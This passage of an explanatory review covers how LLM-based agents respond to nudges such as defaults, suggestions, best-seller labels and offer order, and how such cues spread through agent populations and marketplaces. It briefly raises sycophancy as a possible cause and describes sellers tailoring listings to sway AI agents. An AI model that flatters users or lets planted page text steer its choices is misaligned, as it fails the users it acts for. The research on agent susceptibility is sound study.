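Without a default, people chose the same basket 51% of the time. Three of the stronger reasoning models (o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures. The highlight changes what information costs, so it is not a pure nudge by the definition in the first section.

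Following a nudge often led to a higher score. People earned 161 points without a default and 175 with one, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 with one. The default is the basket with the most prizes, which is usually a good choice, and an agent that accepts it at once spends nothing on uncovering numbers. In the first version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), GPT-4o, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted every default and earned about 179.5 points. People were choosier and earned slightly less, although the difference could be due to chance. So accepting every default was not a mistake in this game, even if the models did it without thinking.

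Random suggestions are a better test of judgement because a suggested basket is no better on average than the others, though the player sees one of its numbers for free. People earned between 171 and 174 points with or without suggestions, while most models earned between 137 and 166 with them. Some of these models also played poorly without suggestions, but GPT-4o matched people at 171 points without them and fell behind once it received them.

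The last nudge gave players six numbers for free at the start. Three were always random. The other three were random in the first version, extreme in the second, and selected as most useful using a mathematical model of human decision-making in the third. People earned 163, 170 and 175 points in the three versions, and GPT-5 earned 172, 177 and 180. Help designed for people also worked for GPT-5 and most of the other models, but not for GPT-4o Mini. It earned between 130 and 138 points in all three versions, which is worse than picking at random, because it spent so many points on uncovering more numbers.

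The models stayed sensitive to nudges even when they were asked to think step by step or shown 12 games that people had played. Built-in reasoning helped more. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, but less often than people did at medium. It accepted 64% of early suggestions at minimal and 60% at low, while at medium its acceptance rate did not differ significantly from people's. But more reasoning did not always help, as Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often at medium than at low.

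Reasoning is also expensive. In games with a default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and over 100 times as much at medium. Removing the nudges instead is unrealistic, because every page has to arrange its options somehow. Cherep said in an interview for *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) that a system might detect and remove attacks, but that "nudges will always exist".

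### Shopping on a realistic website

The basket game is artificial, so *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test in a copy of an online shop. Its program, ABxLab, changes web pages before an agent reads them. Agents based on 17 models saw 50 pairs of products and had to put the better product of each pair in the cart. In two-thirds of the trials, one product carried an extra sentence, such as "This product is a best seller!" The figures below show how many percentage points a higher rating or an extra sentence added to a product's chance of being chosen.

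| | Higher rating | Extra sentence | Extra sentence, when ratings and prices match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 10 | Not tested |

The sentences did not affect GPT-4.1 Nano because it almost always bought the first product it saw. The most effective sentence named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. In later work, Cherep and colleagues found that edited images also shift the choices of models that can process them.

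These results don't establish that agents are generally easier to nudge than people. With the original pairs, only eight of the 17 models responded to the sentences more than people did. The largest effects come from pairs with matching ratings and prices, which no people saw. The human sample was also small, with 30 people making 50 choices each. Some of the ten sentences were incentives rather than nudges, because they offered real benefits such as free shipping or a second product for free. The agents differed from people more clearly in their response to ratings. A higher rating moved 15 of the models by at least 20 points, while its effect on people was too small to distinguish from chance.

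Most agents seemed to rank the evidence, looking first at ratings, then price, then the extra sentence. GPT-5's response to the sentences grew from 13 to 53 points when the products did not otherwise differ. Whether products differed mattered more than how much they differed, and even doubling a product's price had only a modest effect.

In a follow-up experiment, telling the six models that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts" nearly eliminated the effect of expert recommendations. When told that the user valued such recommendations, the models followed them almost every time. A short instruction like this takes far less computation than extra reasoning, but the user has to know in advance which nudges to warn against.

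Percentages also can't show which of two sentences is stronger if both win nearly every choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) instead measured strength by raising the price of the product with the sentence until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, the weakest of the six was worth $1.60 to the seller and the strongest $21.40.

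### Does reasoning protect an agent?

Halimeh and colleagues (September 2026) tested newer models and asked whether reasoning affects all nudges in the same way. They drew on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, reflective one. An automatic nudge, such as a default, works best on someone who doesn't stop to think. A reflective nudge, such as social proof, supplies information and works only on someone who considers it. If agents respond like people, reasoning should make them more resistant to defaults and more responsive to social proof.

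The experiment copied an online grocery shop from an earlier study of people. Each of 3,600 agents used a web browser to buy ingredients for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and coffee beans, for a total of 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw neutral pages. Another third found one product in each pair already selected, and the rest saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the nudged agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so agents that ignored it would pick the nudged product about 50% of the time.

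The agents ran on a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies, with reasoning either off or set to high. Halimeh and colleagues checked that this setting made a difference by asking the same models to count letters in words such as "raspberry" and "waspbewwy". Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it.

The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the nudged product. Its last row comes from a statistical model of all the choices and is not a simple average of the other rows.

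| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Social proof, no reasoning | Social proof, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (larger) | 84% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (smaller) | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (larger) | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (smaller) | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (larger) | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
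| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| All six | 92% | 86% | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held on average. With reasoning, the share of choices that went against the default rose from 8% to 14%, while the share that went against the satisfaction label fell from 4% to 2%. Agents also responded to both nudges more strongly than the people in the original study did.

These averages combine very different results from individual models. Reasoning removed the effect of the default for Gemini 3.5 Flash, weakened it for GPT-5.4, and barely changed it for three of the other four. Without Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average drop would be 4 percentage points instead of 9. Similarly, most of the increase for social proof came from GPT-5.4-mini.

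With reasoning off, each company's smaller model followed the default more often than its larger model did, but followed the satisfaction label less often. Halimeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they treat it as tentative because they tested only three models of each size.

Ceiling effects make the results for social proof harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction label every time, so reasoning could not raise its score. The other two larger models were also close to 100% without reasoning, which may be the only reason the increase appears mainly in the smaller models. Repeating the experiment with Buecheler and colleagues' price increases would show whether reasoning strengthens social proof for the larger models too.

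The results also fit a simpler explanation than dual-process theory, in which the agents responded reasonably to false information. They had to pick their "preferred" product from two similar ones, with no instructions about price or quality. The label's claim about customer satisfaction was relevant to that choice, but the ticked box was little evidence of which milk was better. A careful shopper who believed the label would also have used it and ignored the box.

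### Why do AI agents respond at all?

Nudges work on people largely because people have limited attention, but an agent can read a whole page in moments and does not get bored. An agent may still need shortcuts when it has little computing time for each decision, as GPT-5's results at its minimal setting suggest. Limited computing time cannot be the full explanation, however, because most models in the grocery shop still followed defaults with reasoning set to high.

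Models may have picked up the habit from human writing, which is full of reviews, advertisements and descriptions of people choosing best sellers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines where 32 human-like biases in language models come from. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and then on examples of instructions and good answers (finetuning). Itzhak and colleagues finetuned copies of two models with different pretraining on two different sets of instructions. Sharing the same pretraining made the copies' biases much more similar than sharing the same instructions did. A second pair of models showed the same pattern.

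This supports the idea that the biases come mainly from general text. But the models were small, and none acted as an agent. Imitation also does not explain why some agents respond much more strongly than the people whose writing they learned from.

Another possible explanation is that models treat a default or a suggestion as a mild instruction because developers train them to do as they are told. In the first version of the basket study, Cherep and colleagues suggested a related cause, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Finetuning can strengthen a bias, but it doesn't always shift models in the same direction. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. After finetuning, one model's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while the other's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

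ABxLab's agents obeyed a single sentence about the user, which also fits this explanation. But a general habit of obedience would make agents accept suggestions at any time, whereas o3 Mini accepted more early suggestions than people did and far fewer late ones. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* also reported that, unless Gemini 1.5 Pro had seen examples of human play, it always declined the default basket when the game offered it, then often chose that same basket.

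A third explanation is that agents treat nudges as information. Whoever set a default may have had a good reason, and a best seller may be popular because it is good. Defaults raised earnings in the basket game, and ABxLab's agents relied on recommendations most when they had no other way to tell two products apart. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites similar behaviour in groups, where agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident.

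But agents also respond to nudges that contain no information. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and an identical one with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The sentences state the same fact, but the first was worth one of the largest price increases in the study. Random suggestions in the basket game led some agents to choose worse baskets. If agents treat nudges as information, that explains much of what they do in shops, where labels are often relevant, but some of their responses look like habit.

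To test whether agents follow nudges out of habit or because they treat them as information, an experimenter could tell them that a coin toss had decided which product to preselect or label. An agent that treats nudges as information would then ignore them. Kundu and colleagues' cooperation experiments suggest that some models would still follow them, since some relied on similarity scores that the prompt described as random.

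The age of the models limits all of these findings. The basket game, ABxLab and Buecheler and colleagues' study all used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The newest models in the basket game and ABxLab came out in 2025. Halimeh and colleagues used several models from 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer generations.

Nudges do not necessarily stop working as models improve. In the basket game, where an agent can work out a basket's likely value, the best models of 2025 responded to nudges about as much as people did. The newer models in the grocery shop still followed the satisfaction label at least 83% of the time, but they had no way to calculate which product to prefer. Better reasoning may therefore help mainly when an agent can check the nudge against something, such as a budget, a list of requirements or a payoff it can calculate.

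## How does a change in presentation move a whole population?

A nudge that changes one agent's choice can change a whole population's behavior if every agent sees it, or if the few agents that respond to it influence the rest.

### Thresholds and cascades

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone.

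Granovetter concluded that a group's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members want, since two almost identical crowds can behave very differently. The example also shows how much a well-placed nudge can do. In the second crowd, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 raises the number of rioters from 1 to 100, while lowering another's from 60 to 59 changes nothing.

If r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. The riot stops at about 4 people if the standard deviation is 12, but everyone joins if it is 13. The average threshold is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

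Neither people nor language models behave the same way every time, and this can make a group easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups. In Granovetter's second crowd, one more person joining on impulse would restart the chain, and all 100 would riot.

### How an agent responds to its contacts

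Researchers can rarely measure a person's threshold, because they can't put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times, but they can do this with a language model. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) did so with Mistral 7B, a small model. They told the model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The model then answered yes or no to sharing it.

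The response function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it for four posts by asking about each combination of m and k 200 times. They covered 147 values of k, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

Among these agents, those with more contacts needed to see a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, share a post before sharing it themselves. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post had at most a 1% chance of sharing it, while one that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it had a chance of between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Most threshold models instead assume that people respond either to the number of contacts who have acted or to the fraction.

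| Contacts | Fraction at which the agent is as likely to share as not | Number of contacts this represents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The content of a post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. Under the same condition, agents shared a post about defunding the police 23% of the time, "Migration must be limited" 20% of the time and "Migration must be stopped" 2% of the time.

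In the simulations, an agent that declined to share a post decided again whenever another contact shared it. Its overall probability of having shared the post after m contacts have done so is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If an agent's chance of sharing a post is 10% at the first decision, 20% at the second and 30% at the third, the probability that it shares the post at some point is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. An agent that saw the post only once, after all three of its contacts had shared it, would share it 30% of the time. A platform can increase sharing just by showing the same post again.

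### From one agent to a network

A simple example shows how a response function produces a tipping point. Suppose that in a large random network every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. A share s of the agents starts the process. Let q be the probability that a contact has shared the post without any influence from the agent itself. A contact that did not start the process shares only if at least two of its other three contacts have, which happens with probability 3q² − 2q³. So

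q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

The process starts at q = 0 and stops at the first value of q that solves this equation. If 11% of agents start, the process stops when about 30% of the network has shared the post. If 12% start, there is no solution below q = 1, so everyone shares the post.

Baumann and Starnini did the same kind of calculation with the measured responses and different numbers of contacts, using a mean-field theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. They compared its predictions with simulations in which 1,000 agents each queried the language model at every decision. Agents averaged two contacts in one random network and five in another. In a third network, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more. The table gives the predicted tipping points, the fraction of agents that must share the post at the start for at least half of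 the network to end up sharing it.

| Post | Two contacts on average | Five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Replacing "limited" with "stopped" roughly doubled the tipping point in the two denser networks. If 10% of the agents in the network with hubs start sharing, the "limited" version reaches most of the network and the "stopped" version does not. However, "stopped" is also a stronger demand, so the change is not purely one of wording.

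The full simulations closely matched the theory in all three networks, although the police post and, to a lesser extent, "Migration must be limited" spread slightly earlier than predicted. The close match is unsurprising, because each agent's decision depended only on the post, m and k. The failure of simpler predictions is more informative. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts, the theory predicted that any of the posts would take over the network with hubs if 1% of agents shared it at the start. The actual tipping points were 4% to 13%. The prediction was too low because agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of that network but 94% of the weight in the average, and they share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it.

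Measuring the response in one large group worked no better. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to everyone. Every post took over every network from a start of 0.5% when they applied the response as a fraction, but the posts hardly spread when they applied it as a number. To predict a nudge's effect, designers therefore have to test agents in the situations those agents will face.

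The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and the agents had no memory. Memory would make an agent's later decisions depend on its earlier ones, so the formula for repeated decisions would no longer hold. The theory also becomes less accurate when an agent's contacts are connected to one another, as friends often are. Baumann and Starnini suggest using the method to compare platforms that display the number of sharers, the fraction or neither, but have not yet done so.

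### Defaults in two social dilemmas

A default can reach every agent at once, without spreading from one to another. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested defaults in the common-pool game and in a threshold public-goods game. In the second game, each of four agents has 50 units of money and can contribute up to 30. If the contributions total at least 60, the agents keep the rest of their money. Otherwise they lose 90% of it.

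The experiment used seven models: GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each made a single decision without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model, then calculated the default's "net pull", which is the probability of choosing a value when it is pre-filled minus the probability of choosing it when there is no default. If a model chooses 26 tokens 5% of the time without a default and 90% of the time when 26 is the default, the net pull is 0.85.

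| How the prompt presented the default | Average net pull, common pool | Average net pull, threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the agent can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the agent may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, and the agent should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third wording, which stressed the agent's freedom to choose, had the weakest effect in both games. It weakened helpful defaults as well as harmful ones. The system's suggestion had a stronger effect than the first wording only in the common-pool game, so its apparent authority does not always increase the effect.

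The models differed widely around these averages. When the default was 26 tokens, which serves neither the group nor a self-interested agent in equilibrium, Qwen3.5 chose 26 with a probability of 0.27 under the first wording, 0.90 under the second, 0 under the third and 0.90 under the fourth. GPT-5.1's probability of choosing 26 stayed above 0.9 under all four, and Llama 3.3 almost never chose it. But when the default was 18, Llama 3.3 chose it at least 99% of the time under the first, second and fourth wordings and never under the third.

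A model's behaviour in one game was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other. Under the first wording, the average net pull was 0.61 in the common-pool game and 0 in the threshold game for Gemma 4, and 0.35 and 0.97 respectively for Llama 3.3. A test with one prompt and one game therefore cannot establish that a model resists defaults.

The pull was weaker when agents could choose only 0, 15 or 30, and when the default matched the choice a model already favoured. Part of this may be due to the measure, since a model that already picks a number 80% of the time can have a net pull of at most 0.2 towards it.

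### What a default does to the common pool

If all four agents follow a default in the common-pool game, their earnings depend heavily on its value.

| Default | Total taken | Group earns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 44 | 52.8 |
| 18 | 72 | 36.0 |
| 23 | 92 | 0 |
| 26 | 104 | −31.2 |

Partial compliance with a default can also sharply reduce a group's earnings. In the earlier experiment with people, players who saw no default took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round. A default of 11 lowered this to 12.9, and a default of 23 raised it to 19.8. Four players who took these averages would earn 49.5 with no default, 52.1 with the low one and 25.3 with the high one. The high default would lower the group's earnings by about nine times as much as the low one would raise them. Models moved an average of 5.5 tokens towards 11, which was further than people did, but only 3.3 towards 23, which was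 less.

Even with a good default, agents have an incentive to take more. If three agents follow a default of 11 tokens, the fourth earns 13.2 by following it too, but 21.8 by taking 29.5. If only two agents follow the default and the other two respond optimally, the followers earn 6.4 each, while the other two take 23.3 and earn 13.6 each. The followers are worse off than in the ordinary equilibrium, where each agent earns 8.5, so their principals have a reason to switch to agents that ignore the default. The fee described earlier removes most of the incentive to take more. With the fee, if the other three take 11, the fourth agent would take only 12.25.

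In the threshold game, a cooperative default can sustain itself. If three agents contribute 15, the fourth keeps 35 by also contributing 15, but only 5 by contributing nothing. But a default of 0 is just as stable, because no agent can reach the target of 60 alone, and each ends up with 5. As in the game of Chicken, a nudge is most useful where agents need help settling on one of several equilibria.

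### Why copies of one model do not average out

In a large group, independent errors mostly cancel out, but shared errors do not. If each of n agents makes a choice with variance σ², and the correlation between any two choices is ρ, the variance of the average choice is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. Copies of one model share an error whenever they read the same prompt and its wording biases the model in one direction.

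With a default of 26, for example, GPT-5.4 chose 26 with probabilities of 0.27, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.38 under the four wordings. Suppose a designer who doesn't know these figures picks a wording at random and shows it to 1,000 copies of the model. On average, 51% of them will choose 26. The correlation between two copies' choices is 0.21, which is the variance of the four probabilities (0.053) divided by the variance of a single choice (0.25). The share of copies that choose 26 therefore has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent agents. It varies about as much as it would in a group of five independent agents.

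Shared errors also lower the average earnings from a common pool, because once the group takes too much, each extra token reduces its earnings by more than the last. Suppose four agents each take 11.5 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If they err independently, the group earns an average of 49.3. If they all make the same error, it earns an average of 38.5, even though each agent is just as accurate.

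Using models from several developers may not prevent a change in wording from shifting the whole population, because different models can respond to wording in the same way. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families an imaginary vote. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of the voters choose B. B made up 4.3% of answers when the wording began by stating that A was safe and B could be fatal, and 68.8% when it said that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

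Under the first wording, everyone who chose B would have died in the story, while under the second everybody would have survived. The share choosing B rose in every model family, from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's. Mixing models would therefore have reduced the shared error but not removed it. The models could not communicate, so the whole group shifted without any agent influencing another.

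### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents that do influence one another can develop a shared bias that none had at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds but did not know it belonged to a larger group. Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did this within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

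Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even when agents had no initial preference. With a choice between Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, an estimated 48.7% in their second, and 56.3% in their third. M gained ground because agents treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each success with M made M more likely in later rounds, so a slight difference grew into a convention. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this bias.

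Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for the older Llama 2. In a comparable laboratory experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. The share of agents needed also depended on which letter the group was using. Groups based on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A designer who wants a convention to last should therefore test which label or format is hardest to dislodge. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

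Measured tipping points can also depend on how long an experiment runs. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the change happened within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated simpler agents that copy what they have seen most often around them. In many settings, a committed minority always won given enough time, and it won sooner if its members moved around the network. A minority that fails in a short test may therefore succeed in a marketplace that runs for months.

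### When the first offer wins

The order in which agents see their options can also shape a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and pay for an order. One of its markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The order of search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. When a list showed three identical businesses, these models chose each about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B, however, picked the third one 57% to 67% of the time. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 compared offers the most, but when hiring contractors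 it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Accepting the first good offer saves time and is reasonable when later offers are likely to be similar. But when most customers' agents do it, a business gains more by replying quickly than by lowering its price or improving its product. If three restaurants offer the same meal and one always replies first, agents that never wait will always order from that one.

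The habit may also explain why agents did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers sometimes arrived first.

A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. The leading models treated search results evenly, which suggests they might then compare the offers, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

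## Who designs the choices that AI agents face, and in whose interest?

A marketplace that held all offers until a deadline would help customers whose agents accept the first offer they receive, but its operator might earn more by letting businesses pay to reply faster. Sellers also choose the wording of their own listings, so the customer's agent picks from a page that other people designed for their own purposes.

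Frey and Ethayarajh call some of these designs mecha-nudges, meaning changes in presentation that systematically influence AI agents without making the same choice materially harder for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, a phrase that a shopping agent responds to but a person already reading the reviews may ignore. The definition depends on the effect, not the motive, so a seller who copies a successful rival's wording can mecha-nudge agents without knowing it.

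### How honest information can persuade

Frey and Ethayarajh build on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how to influence people by choosing what information they receive. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, but the prosecutor only wants convictions. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation honestly but can choose what to investigate.

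Without evidence, the judge would acquit all 100 defendants, because each is probably innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. That result is right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The judge knows exactly how the test works and still cannot do better by ignoring it.

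With this test, the judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if the judge acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. A marketplace could use a "recommended" badge in the same way. If 30 of its 100 products suit a user, it could give the badge to those 30 and to 30 others, and an agent that requires at least a 50% chance that a product suits its user would be willing to buy any of the 60.

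This theory assumes that the receiver can make full use of any information. Frey and Ethayarajh instead measure usable information, which is what a particular kind of reader can extract from a text. For example, encrypting a sentence preserves its information, but a translation program can no longer use that information. They compare how well a model predicts a decision with and without the text. If a decision is equally likely to be yes or no, a model without the text gives the right answer a probability of 50%. If the text raises this to 80%, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for a perfect prediction.

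### Six million listings on Etsy

Frey and Ethayarajh applied this measure to Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Their data covered about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 5 million from after it. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass over listings sampled from each period. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict those decisions from the listings' text, and tested it on listings it had not seen.

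The average listing contained 0.645 bits of machine-usable information before ChatGPT and 0.788 bits after it. This rise of 0.143 bits is 40% of the largest possible rise, 0.355 bits. It means that the typical probability the model assigned to the right answer rose from about 78% to 86%.

| Comparison | Change in usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT | 0.143 |
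| The same, controlling for price, reviews, ratings and discounts | 0.117 |
| Old Etsy listings before and after GPT-5-mini rewrote them | 0.019 |
| Drug labels before and after ChatGPT | 0.003 |
| Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT, for human readers | −0.015 |

The drug labels served as a control because manufacturers write them to official templates and have little room to adapt them to AI. A similar rise in the labels would have suggested a general trend or a fault in the method. The rewritten listings show that AI-assisted writing explains little of the rise.

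The timing also fits an adaptation to AI. Usable information jumped in the first half of 2023, then declined for a year. It rose again after October 2024, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Search, which can read live listings.

For the human comparison, 525 people with valid answers each judged up to 20 listings. They also estimated the chance that someone who had the listing and a few facts about them would guess their choice. The change of −0.015 bits was too small to distinguish from zero. This measure is weaker than the one for machines because it relies on people's estimates of their own predictability rather than on actual predictions.

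The study is observational, so it cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. Some sellers may have written for AI agents, while others may have copied successful shops or used a chatbot as a test reader. Sellers may also have started offering goods that are easier to judge. The controls make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

A model's decision can be easy to predict and still be unfavourable. The word "junk", for example, tended to make a model's decision easier to predict, and most listings that contained it were rejected. Among listings the model would select, an extra bit of usable information was associated with 82% more reviews after ChatGPT's release. The figure fell to 15.5% when Frey and Ethayarajh compared listings from the same seller and controlled for the listings' age.

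### Who judges whether a nudge helped?

A mecha-nudge can be useful, since a clearer listing may help an agent find what its user wants. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, nudges should make choosers better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, considers this standard easy to apply to people who already know what they want, such as a heart patient who welcomes reminders to take his medicine. It also works for people who want help with self-control, such as a smoker trying to quit.

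The standard is less helpful when the nudge creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is happy with whichever health plan is the default, cheap or expensive, so either default is acceptable by her own judgement. Sunstein concludes that the designer must then look at her welfare directly, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replied that such approval may not last. A patient may agree to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits, then regret it after reading a website that stresses the risks. If the patient's judgement depends on the context, a designer cannot use it to decide which context the patient should choose in.

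When an agent chooses for a user, the user lives with the result. The agent's verdict is a poor test of the nudge, because an agent that bought the preselected milk might have defended the other milk just as readily if that had been preselected. The user is a better judge, and delegation makes the user's judgement easier to test. An auditor can run the same agent on the same instructions with and without the nudge, then ask the user which purchase is better without revealing which one the nudge produced. The user's answer may still depend on how the auditor presents the two purchases, so this does not fully answer Sugden's objection, but the seller no longer controls the presentation.

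Advertisers, platform operators and developers also have a stake in what agents choose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, defaults and commercial incentives, without attacking it. Whether this influence is acceptable can depend on whose interests it serves and what the user understands.

### A default that helps the group but costs the user

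The common pool shows how the possible judges can disagree. Suppose four users' agents share the pool, and the platform that runs it is choosing between two defaults. Both would reduce the total to 46 tokens, and all the agents will follow the one the platform picks.

| | User A earns | Each other user earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 8.5 | 8.5 | 33.9 |
| Default of 11.5 tokens for everyone | 13.2 | 13.2 | 52.9 |
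| Default of 5 for user A and 13.7 for the others | 5.8 | 15.7 | 52.9 |

User A would want the platform to introduce the equal default, because A's agent would then earn 13.2 rather than 8.5. But A would not want that agent to follow the default when the others do, because it could earn 20.7 by taking more. A would not want the platform to introduce the unequal default, or A's own agent to follow it.

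The developer of A's agent should side with A. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) draws on agency law, under which those who act for others owe them loyalty, care and obedience. By that standard, a developer that secretly made the agent accept 5 tokens would fail A, even if the other three users were also its customers. But the developer could offer A a setting that follows a default as long as everyone else does.

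The platform's preference depends on how it makes money. If it takes a share of what users earn, it gains from either default. If it charges a small fee for each token, it may prefer no default, because the agents take 73.6 tokens without one instead of 46.

A public body acting for all four users might accept even the unequal default, depending on how it measures welfare. The other three users together gain 21.8, so they could compensate A for its loss of 2.7, but paying A would turn the nudge into a mechanism. Sunstein's standard does not settle this case, because he treats nudges meant to protect other people, such as automatic enrolment in green energy, separately from nudges meant to help the chooser.

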